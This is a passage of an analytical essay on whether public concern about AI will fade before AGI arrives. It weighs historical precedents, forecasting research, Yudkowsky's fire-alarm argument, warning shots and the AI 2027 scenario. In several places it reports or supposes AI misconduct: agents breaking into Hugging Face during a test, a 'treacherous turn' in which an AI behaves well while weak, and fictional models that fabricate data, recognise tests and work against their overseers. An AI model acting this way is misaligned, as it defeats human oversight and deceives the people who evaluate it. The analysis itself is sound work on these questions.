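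| After arrival | Recombinant DNA | First experiments, by 1973 | 1976–77 | Regulation, demonstrated safety |
| After arrival | Cars in American cities | Model T, 1908 | 1920s | Organised persuasion, familiarity |
| After arrival, then returned | Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1954–62, early 1980s | Regulation (the test ban), rival issues |
| After arrival, then returned | Nuclear power | First US plant, 1957 | 1979–86 | Unclear; years without a major accident probably helped |
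| No lasting fall by 2018 | Genetically modified food | First US sales, 1994 | Late 1990s in Europe, later in the US | None |

Only the year-2000 problem strictly fits the claim that concern fades before arrival, and it was a fault in existing machines rather than a new technology. None of the six technologies clearly fits. Recombinant DNA would fit if arrival meant the first medicine on sale, and IVF might fit, but nobody polled the public properly before 1978. We can't estimate the odds for an eighth case from seven chosen because they left good records, but these seven make it hard to present fading before arrival as the normal pattern.

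Familiarity, the process Altman relies on, isn't enough to explain why concern fell in any of these cases. It probably helped with cars and IVF, where people could see the benefit for themselves. In the other cases, concern fell after someone had acted on the danger, or appeared to. Governments stopped the fallout, Cambridge passed its ordinance and engineers fixed the computers. If AI follows these examples, concern is more likely to fade because people believe someone has made AI safe than because AI has become familiar.

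AI also keeps changing after its release more than most of these technologies did. A doctor performing IVF in 1990 was doing much the same thing as the doctors who helped Louise Brown's parents, so every healthy child was evidence that the next would be healthy too. A safe year with one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, because the successor may be able to do things the earlier model couldn't.

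When a technology on the list did change in an important way, concern came back. In 1954, nine years after Hiroshima, a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped there spread ash across the Pacific, and Americans became more frightened than they had been in 1945. Gene-splicing had been uncontroversial for over a decade when concern returned because companies began selling food made with it. The women who approved of IVF in 1978 approved of a particular use of it. More than two thirds of the women Harris surveyed didn't want to choose their baby's characteristics, which nobody could have inferred from the support for Louise Brown's parents.

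## How historians and sociologists judge predictions about public reaction

Historians and sociologists study predictions about public reaction as well as the reactions themselves. They ask who is making a prediction, who gains if others believe it, and which past events it leaves out. Hardly anyone has checked how often such predictions come true. The closest precedent is from the early 2000s, when nanotechnology researchers predicted that public enthusiasm for their work would turn to disgust. That doesn't seem to have happened.

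### What a forecast does to the people who hear it

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that it would keep doubling. Chip-makers came to plan their products around his forecast because they expected to lose customers to competitors if they fell behind it, and their efforts helped make the forecast true.

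Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, how engineers promise a result to win support and then have to deliver it once their backers accept the promise. His work helped start the sociology of expectations, which *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* defines as the study of how people in science and technology informally produce and circulate expectations. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a collection of this research in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, arguing that expectations bring in the money and allies a technology needs before it works.

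Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend looking "at" the future rather than "into" it. That means asking how people are using a forecast today, for example to raise money or coordinate their work, before asking whether it is accurate.

A forecast about the public mood can also change what people do. A senator who believes that alarm about AGI will last two weeks has little reason to spend a year on an AI bill. An investor who believes the same thing will worry less about strict regulation. A frightened person may feel reassured, or may feel foolish and stop mentioning the fear.

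But the forecast can also backfire. In Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)* (2026), the technology analyst Sara Watson says people are resisting the "inevitability framing" of AI and object to companies adding it to their software and devices without their consent. Telling them they will soon stop minding seems more likely to annoy than calm them.

Brown and Michael also warn that people tend to revise their memories of their past expectations to fit what happened, and then base their next prediction on the revised memory. Altman may have done this when he recalled that the world "freaked out" for a week or two after AI passed the Turing test. If he was thinking of the months after ChatGPT came out, Pew's surveys recorded a lasting jump in concern then, which contradicts his account.

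### Who gains if people expect calm

OpenAI needs investors, customers, sites for data centres and lawmakers who will let it carry on. A belief that public alarm will be brief helps it with all of these. Until April 2026, its contract with Microsoft gave it another reason to want AGI to seem unremarkable.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how the heads of AI companies present the future, comparing Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" with one that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the following month. Both essays describe powerful AI as the next step in human history, although it is also the result of decisions by particular companies and their investors. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, but adds in the same sentence that the upside is "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to manage the risks. He says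 most jobs will change more slowly than people think, and compares today's workers to lamplighters, whose job nobody now wants.

Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation and that humanitarian language can help with regulators, but thinks the essays also establish their authors as the people with authority to say what AI will mean for everyone else. This is a close reading of two documents, though, and Barkett didn't study how anyone received them. If Altman meant his essay to calm the public, it had no visible effect on Pew's measure of concern.

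Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why promises about AGI can keep attracting money. Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment when a product falls short. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "deep hype" because its promises are about transforming civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check them now. The prediction that worry will fade before AGI can't be checked either unless someone fixes a date for AGI. The paper is theoretical, though, and its claim that AGI is not technically feasible looks less secure after the models of 2026.

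These arguments about motive have limits, because OpenAI could gain from alarm as well as from calm. When Altman warned about AI in 2023 and proposed a licensing agency, critics said the warnings made his product sound powerful and that licences would burden smaller rivals. If OpenAI's interests can explain both his warnings and his reassurances, we can't use those interests to decide which to disbelieve.

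Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A car dealer's word that a car is reliable is weak evidence because he would probably say the same about a bad one. A sensible buyer therefore checks the repair records instead of assuming the car is unreliable. Likewise, people who discount what Altman says about public alarm should rely on polls and history rather than assume the opposite. Altman knows more than almost anyone about what OpenAI's next models can do, but that gives him no special knowledge of how the public will feel about them.

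### The nanotechnology backlash that didn't come

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about swarms of tiny robots that hunt living things. The following year Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told the House Committee on Science that the "public relations nightmare" the book could cause frightened her as much as the robots might frighten some lay people.

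Colvin said that people usually greet a new technology with "wow", but that concerns about it, "if handled poorly", can turn the "wow" into "yuck" and eventually bankrupt an industry. Her example was genetically modified food. She thought nanotechnology could avoid the same fate. The founders of the Human Genome Project had committed at least 3% of its annual research budget to studying the effects on society, and she believed the resulting debate was why the project had met so little opposition.

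In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called beliefs like this folk theories. A folk theory is an expectation that is based on some experience but that nobody has checked systematically. People keep it because it suits their purposes and helps them decide what to do next. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, summarises the three groups that Rip found.

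Rip thought the idea that public reaction moves from "wow" to "yuck" misrepresented genetic engineering. *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) quotes him as saying that critical debate "was present from the beginning". Campaigners had been attacking gene-splicing for twenty years by 1996, when British shoppers bought genetically modified tomato purée without fuss.

Another was the "hype cycle" popularised by the consultancy Gartner, in which inflated expectations give way to disillusionment and then to steady usefulness. Rip thought people had mistaken this plausible story for an empirical finding.

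He called the remaining belief "nanophobia-phobia", the insiders' exaggerated fear that the public would be afraid. Many insiders had expected a film of *Prey* to cause a major backlash. But among the few people who had read the book, more came away interested and positive about nanotechnology. Rip had seen something similar in 1982, when he studied attitudes to chemistry. The public was less positive than chemists, but much less hostile than chemists expected.

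Surveys over the next few years found little sign of a backlash. Besley's (2010) review, *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, found that news coverage was rare and mostly about progress. In annual American surveys from 2006 to 2009, between 37% and 49% of people had heard nothing about nanotechnology. In a European survey from 2004, 29% thought it would improve their way of life over the next twenty years, 6% thought it would make things worse and 53% didn't know enough to answer.

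Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys on nanotechnology from North America, Europe and Japan, conducted between 2002 and 2009. People who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one, and 44% had no opinion. Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech — For Now* noted around that time that there had been no sustained outcry, but that opinions could easily change.

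In an American comparison summarised by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government programme, nanotechnology researchers saw higher risks to health and the environment than the public did. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, an Australian survey from 2015, found the reverse, with 66% of the public and 27% of academics agreeing that nanotechnology was a risk to health. The results are hard to compare because the American study surveyed nanotechnology specialists and the two studies asked different questions. People can also agree that something carries a risk and still think it is worth having.

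Colvin's forecast was conditional, and the US government did some of what she recommended. The National Science Foundation paid for two university centres to study nanotechnology's place in society, and Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* describes heading off public resistance as one of the reasons people gave for funding such work. A defender of Colvin could therefore say that the precautions worked. But they seem unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of public resistance, because outreach can't have reassured the many people who had never heard of nanotechnology. More probably, nothing happened to make those people notice it.

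The public's calm about nanotechnology was also not very secure. In *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) concluded that people's good opinion of the technology rested on hope and fascination, and that they knew little about it. They thought people saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening image of what could go wrong.

People who expect worry about AI to fade predict alarm first and acceptance later, the reverse of what nanotechnologists forecast for their own field. Both predictions assume that public opinion will repeat the stages of one half-remembered precedent. Nanotechnology shows the risk of forecasting this way, but its quiet reception is a poor guide to AI. Most Americans have heard of AI, about half are mainly concerned about it, and since the break-in at Hugging Face they have had a frightening incident to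 think about.

### Whether worry comes from ignorance

Many scientists assume that people worry about a technology because they don't understand it, and will worry less as they learn more. Sociologists call this the deficit model because it attributes the worry to a deficit of knowledge. People who expect the public to calm down as it uses AI are often making the same assumption.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, became its best-known critic through his research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills where the sheep grazed. In June the government banned farmers in the area from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. They had relied on their knowledge of clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acidic, peaty hill soils, plants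 kept absorbing it, and the government didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012.

Wynne found that the farmers came to distrust the scientists for reasons that had little to do with ignorance of radiation. They had heard experts make confident predictions and then withdraw them. The experts had also ignored what the farmers knew about hill sheep, including that the sheep would do badly if penned for an experiment. Many farmers remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant and the secrecy that followed. Their distrust was a judgement about the institutions based on experience, so teaching them about caesium would not have changed it.

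Some Americans seem to be judging AI in a similar way. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, as saying that many Americans, based on "the history of technology over the last 20 years", aren't convinced they will be among the winners. If he is right, their worry depends on how they think technology companies have treated them, so it may persist even if chatbots improve, and it could grow if companies break another promise.

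Knowledge does make some difference to people's attitudes. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science were slightly more favourable towards it. Besley reports that in the nanotechnology surveys, people who were more aware of the technology also approved of it slightly more. In a 2006 American experiment, after reading a few paragraphs about nanotechnology, some groups, including men and Republicans, were more likely to move from having no opinion to thinking the benefits outweighed the risks. Another study suggested that such information mainly prompts people to apply the values they already hold, so the same facts can push them in different directions. People's trust in scientists, regulators and businesses, and their general view of science, also often predicted their attitudes.

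Learning more about AI may make people slightly more favourable towards it on average, but losing trust in AI companies could easily cancel that effect.

### Whether past fears were mistaken

People who expect concern about AI to fade often point out that earlier generations feared machines and were wrong, but historians disagree about how wrong those generations were.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, takes the most optimistic view. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), he and his coauthors, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, identify worries that have recurred since the Industrial Revolution: that machines would leave people without work, that technology would make life less humane, and that progress was about to stop. In 1821, for example, the economist David Ricardo argued that machinery could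 harm workers as a class. Mokyr and his coauthors think predictions of lasting mass unemployment have mostly been wrong. But they say wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working life to catch up, so many displaced workers never saw the benefit.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who taught at Harvard, argued that people oppose new products because they expect to lose income, power or part of their identity, and rarely just because the products are new. American dairy farmers, for example, campaigned against margarine. Congress taxed it in 1886, and several states required sellers to dye it pink. The federal tax lasted until 1950, by which time consumers had had plenty of time to get used to margarine, but the dairy industry still had income to lose.

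Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks many of the people who fought machines understood their situation correctly. *The Technology Trap* (2019) distinguishes technologies that help workers do their jobs from those that replace them. It draws on the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. A skilled weaver who lost his living in 1810 would gain nothing from the higher wages of the 1860s. In Frey's account, resistance faded when ordinary workers began to share in the gains.

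These accounts agree on most of the facts. Mokyr and colleagues mainly ask whether machines permanently reduced the need for workers, which has not happened so far. Frey asks whether the workers who objected were right about how machines would affect their own lives, and many were. Juma's cases show that a fear can be accurate for the people who hold it and still be a bad reason to restrict a technology for everyone else.

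This research gives little reason to expect fears about job loss to fade before AGI. English farm labourers were still smashing threshing machines in 1830, more than a decade after the main Luddite attacks on textile machinery ended. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) found that riots that year were more common in places that had adopted the machines, and that the effect was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby. Access to other work seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the machines.

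The Luddites came up repeatedly in arguments about AI in 2026. Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reports that David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, dismissed the claim that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Writers who know the history object to that use of the word. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* says the real Luddites were concerned about who controlled the technology and what it did to people. Bateman and Merchant (2026) make a similar argument in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the movement, sees workplace AI as part of a centuries-old struggle in which employers use new machines to weaken workers' position.

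Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* comes closer to a prediction. It argues that economic opposition to AI will be noisy but "ultimately fruitless", because a cheap new technology usually has many more winners than losers. Most Britons in the 1810s stood to gain from cheaper cloth, while there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites.

However, people can fail to stop a technology and still worry about it. Transformer also reports that the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. People who stopped attacking machines then may have been as angry as before. Transformer concedes that AI could be different, because it threatens lawyers, doctors and accountants, who are a larger share of the population than the skilled textile workers were and have far more political influence.

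### Choosing which history to learn from

Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, observes that people often imagine a technology's future by telling stories about the past and expecting parts of that past to continue. The future they imagine depends on which stories they choose.

The easiest mistake in judging past fears is to consider only those that now look silly. Pessimists Archive, a popular online project, collects old newspaper warnings about bicycles, novels and radio. But some warnings proved correct. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain didn't ban the last kinds until 1999. A reader makes the same objection in a comment beneath the Transformer article, saying that Plato was wrong about writing but that critics of algorithmic social media were "essentially correct".

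For a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless scares about health or the environment. They judged only four to be clear false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists hadn't settled the question. The report favoured precaution, and another team might have classified some cases differently, but it would have to reclassify a great many to show that alarms are usually false. Most of these alarms came from specialists, so the result is better evidence about expert warnings than about popular fears.

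Judging from technologies in daily use can also make it seem that public resistance always gives way, because these are mostly the technologies that overcame it. This leaves out abandoned projects, such as the US government's plan in the 1960s to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. The government gave up the plan after years of public opposition and doubts about the cost, and few people remember it now.

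If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it. We would therefore find no correct predictions of extinction in the historical record whether the danger had been small or large, so their absence should reassure us much less than a similar record for bridge collapses would.

Another mistake is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, found unusual versions of this belief in nanotechnology and traced them to the field's roots in futurism. At the same hearing where Colvin gave her warning, the inventor Ray Kurzweil told the House Committee on Science that many nanotechnologies were inevitable, and that the people worried about them were "the same voices" that had worried too much about modified crops. Worries about fallout and gene-splicing eased after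 governments acted on them, and other decisions could have prolonged those worries. A determinist may overlook this and assume that acceptance comes automatically with time.

Forecasters also tend to treat "the public" as if everyone in it reacts the same way. Foresight Institute's *Nanophobia-phobia* quotes Richard Jones's complaint that scientists too often treat the public as "an undifferentiated mass". In the Australian survey, women were more likely than men to see nanotechnology as a risk, and the public was more worried about it in food (85%) than in medicines (71%). Younger and older Americans' views on AI have also been moving in opposite directions, so a prediction that people will get used to AI needs to specify which groups it covers.

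### Whether anyone has kept score

Researchers have scored forecasts about technology itself. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges considered fewer than half of these forecasts correct and on time, though about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct. Shannon Fye and colleagues scored a larger collection in 2013 and found that forecasts based on measured trends were more accurate than those based on other methods, including expert opinion.

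Nobody seems to have done the same for forecasts of how the public will react to new technologies. Such forecasts are often too vague to score. Colvin gave no date for the backlash she predicted and didn't say how many people would have to feel disgusted for it to count. Altman gave a figure of two weeks but didn't say how to measure the alarm.

The closest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues began in the spring of 2020. They asked 86 teams, made up mostly of social scientists, to predict monthly measures of American society over the following year, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Grossmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that the social scientists were, on average, no more accurate than members of the public or simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the future would resemble the historical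 average. Teams did better when they knew the subject well and used simple models based on past data. The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to predict, and none of the questions was about technology, but the result gives little reason to trust anyone's confident forecast of the public mood.

The prediction that concern will fade can be judged by whether it does better than the simplest rule for Pew's question, which is that each survey will give the same result as the one before. Since 2021, that rule would have been right to within two points in four surveys out of five. It would have missed the 2023 figure by 14 points because it took no account of ChatGPT's release. A ten-point fall in concern before AGI arrives would be a change nearly as large, in the opposite direction.

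## Opposite predictions, and whether less concern would mean less danger

People who reject the fading claim disagree about what will happen instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2017 that nothing would alarm people in time. Others expect accidents to frighten the public before AGI arrives, and in the scenario *AI 2027*, public hostility is still growing when AGI arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adjust in the ordinary way. Even if one of these forecasts is right, we would still need to know whether less concern means less danger.

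### The fire-alarm argument

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke gradually entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

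If each of those three students had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone responded in only three groups in eight. The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and then took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm solves this social problem. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

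He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent, because people can always explain a sign of progress away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Experts don't reliably see breakthroughs coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

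Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group gave a 50% chance that within 44 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers couldn't estimate what they had been asked to estimate. But readers of his essay pointed out that the second group had just estimated when several increasingly difficult jobs would be automated, and may have pushed their last answer later to be consistent.

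*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as milestones that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, provided that experts had agreed in advance what it would mean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, but experts had made no such agreement, and the argument about AGI continued as before.

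The events of 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would stay disputed, but too pessimistic about embarrassment keeping people quiet. Even when OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era, specialists disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. But by then people didn't need an agreed sign before they could say they were frightened. In April, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the backlash was starting to turn violent. That month somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, the 20-year-old suspect had written a manifesto about AI's threat to human existence. By September the head of a leading AI company was calling for the industry to slow down.

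Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this, writing that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel able to say AGI was perhaps ten years off. The alarm of 2026 fits his account if AGI is now very close, but it came much earlier than he expected if AGI is decades away.

He was also writing mainly about whether researchers would start working on safety, which takes more than permission to worry. One reader noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Nobody has practised for AGI, and people who want to act on the danger disagree about what to do.

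### Warning shots

A warning shot is an accident or near miss that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. It differs from Yudkowsky's fire alarm because it needn't show that AGI is near. People who expect warning shots think that AI systems will fail in small ways before large ones, and that the small failures will frighten people into taking precautions.

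Suppose there are twenty survivable accidents for every catastrophic one, and they happen in random order. The chance that a survivable accident comes first is 20/21, or about 95%. But this calculation applies only if the same sort of fault causes both kinds of accident. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with dangerous goals behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to shut it down otherwise. The most dangerous systems might then cause the fewest small accidents, and most of the warnings would come from clumsy ones.

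The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence so far for the warning-shot view, because it alarmed people and OpenAI later paused training. It is less certain that the response will last. COVID-19 killed millions of people and was a very clear warning about worse pandemics. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for the next one, but Congress never provided most of the money.

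### Public hostility in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific forecast of public reaction. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group defended the Gallup result below in a follow-up, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

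| Date in the scenario | Public reaction |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people attend an anti-AI protest in Washington |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI; 25% of people approve of the company and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35 |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's net rating is falling towards −40 |
| During 2027 | 4% of Americans name AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem |

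In this story, people dislike AI mainly because they think large technology companies are plotting to take their jobs. They are right to be worried, but much of what they should worry about is secret. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so stopping would risk OpenBrain's lead. The White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular and offers job training and unemployment insurance, but it carries on because it fears losing to China more than it fears public disapproval.

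The 4% forecast looks low for a year in which AI transforms the world. The AI Futures Project replied that AI's most frightening capabilities would stay secret, and that answers to Gallup's question change little even when many people are worried. Only 1% had named climate change the month before.

Critics have disputed the forecast from both sides. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained expected more public anger about AI that can hack by itself. Max Harms, another commentator, thought the public wouldn't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than the scenario suggests. The group answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would get worse as people lost their jobs. The writer Anton Leicht objected that a backlash would itself slow AI down. The group thinks the public would have little time to interfere, because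 the crucial stage would take only about a year and happen mostly inside companies.

Public unrest is also one of several events that could make the scenario wrong. In the group's example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. None is likely enough on its own to include in a story about the most likely future. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

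AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. It didn't grade the figures for protests or approval, which concern later dates. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace, OpenBrain would announce AGI in about September 2028 instead of July 2027. But there is no particular reason for public opinion to slow by the same amount.

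September 2028 would be in the middle of a presidential campaign. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in that election. AI ranked eleventh among sixteen issues before the 2026 midterms, so voters' priorities would have to change quickly. McGuire expects AI's effects on daily life to cause that change. If he is right, AI's importance to voters will be rising steeply at about the time some forecasters expect AGI.

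### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from people and organisations changing how they work, which is slowest. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and jobs around them.

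If AI arrives this slowly, people will have time to find specific harms and regulate them, as they did with cars. Fear of a sudden catastrophe could then fade because none had happened, while arguments about jobs, discrimination and the power of AI companies continued. This is an inference from the essay, which doesn't itself forecast public opinion.

The Hugging Face break-in exposes a weakness in this argument. A hospital's slow purchasing process limits how quickly AI can help or harm its patients, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, without any customer having to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they also recommend treating the control of AI partly as a security problem. A company can give its agents as little access as possible, monitor them and shut them off when they misbehave. Those measures might well have prevented the break-in. It is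 harder to say whether they would contain a system much better at hacking than the people who designed the measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor are much more optimistic about that than Yudkowsky.

### The same calm, opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky and Altman could agree that AGI will arrive without much alarm. Altman thinks people will stay fairly calm because society adapts, progress is continuous and the worst dangers come later. Yudkowsky thinks they may stay calm because the evidence is open to dispute and nobody wants to look foolish. He thinks the danger would be just as great if everyone were alarmed.

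Disagreements like theirs may be less about values than they seem. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted each step into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes.

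In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues contrast Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. The study uses a narrow sample, guests on one podcast, and examines what they said, which may differ from their real reasons.

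Altman and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether people can recover from failures. Altman's policy of gradual release depends on society learning from mistakes while the stakes are low. If those lessons still apply to superintelligence, public calm when AGI arrives would be a good sign, or at least harmless. But if a single failure of superintelligence would be final, people who stayed calm when AGI arrived would have wasted some of the little time they had left.

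### Four combinations of concern and danger

Concern and danger can vary separately, as earlier technologies showed:

| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern** | Genetically modified food in the United States in 2018, as far as scientists could tell | Radioactive fallout from bomb tests in 1959 |
| **Low concern** | Computers in December 1999, after engineers had repaired them | Nuclear arsenals in the late 1960s |

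The fading claim is a prediction that the public will be unconcerned about AI when AGI arrives. The consequences depend on whether AI is safe. If it is, people who stop worrying gain peace of mind and perhaps better medicines sooner, but if it is dangerous, they lose their main reason to pay for precautions.

A fall in concern is evidence that an AI is safe only if the fall would have been less likely had the AI been dangerous. Suppose we start out thinking a system has a 50% chance of being safe. People have watched it go through demanding tests, and we think their concern would fall 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. If concern then falls, we should raise our estimate to 80%. If people would get bored at the same rate whether or not the system was safe, we should leave the estimate at 50%.

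Ruth, the school secretary, has checked hundreds of her chatbot's letters for invented dates. If she finds fewer each month and stops worrying about them, her calm is good evidence that the chatbot now invents fewer dates. But she can't tell from the letters whether the supplier is secretly copying pupils' records, whether the chatbot will give dangerous advice to one pupil in 100,000, or whether children who learn to write with it will write badly at eighteen. For now, her experience would be the same whether or not those harms were real.

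An AI that can deceive people makes hidden harm especially difficult to rule out. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, one of OpenBrain's models sometimes fabricates data. Researchers catch it less often as training goes on, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. A later model behaves well in tests partly because it can recognise them, since they are shorter and simpler than its real work. The scenario shows why a falling number of reported incidents might reassure people too much. To learn more, researchers would need a test that the model couldn't recognise, or a way to inspect its reasoning directly.

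Concern can also change the danger. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure from surveys of AI researchers. When both governments think losing control would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. When their concern is low enough, both race. Between these levels of concern, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to catch up.

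The governments in this model act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. If they become complacent, they may race even though the real danger is unchanged. But the model contains no voters, so public concern matters only if it influences leaders. In *AI 2027* it barely does, and the White House keeps racing despite public opposition because it fears a Chinese lead more than loss of control.

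### Normalization of deviance

Experts can also lose their concern even while they see evidence of danger accumulate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed.

In 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings on the shuttle's second flight, though the design didn't allow for any erosion. They investigated, calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. More damage appeared on later flights, and each time they compared it with what they had already accepted. The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that the rings might not seal in the cold, but managers overruled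 them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to meet a schedule. Their organisation had gradually redefined a warning sign as normal. Unlike ordinary habituation, which happens in one person's mind, the organisation's lower level of concern became part of its paperwork, where new staff would learn it.

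Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was weak evidence that it was safe. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that some NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

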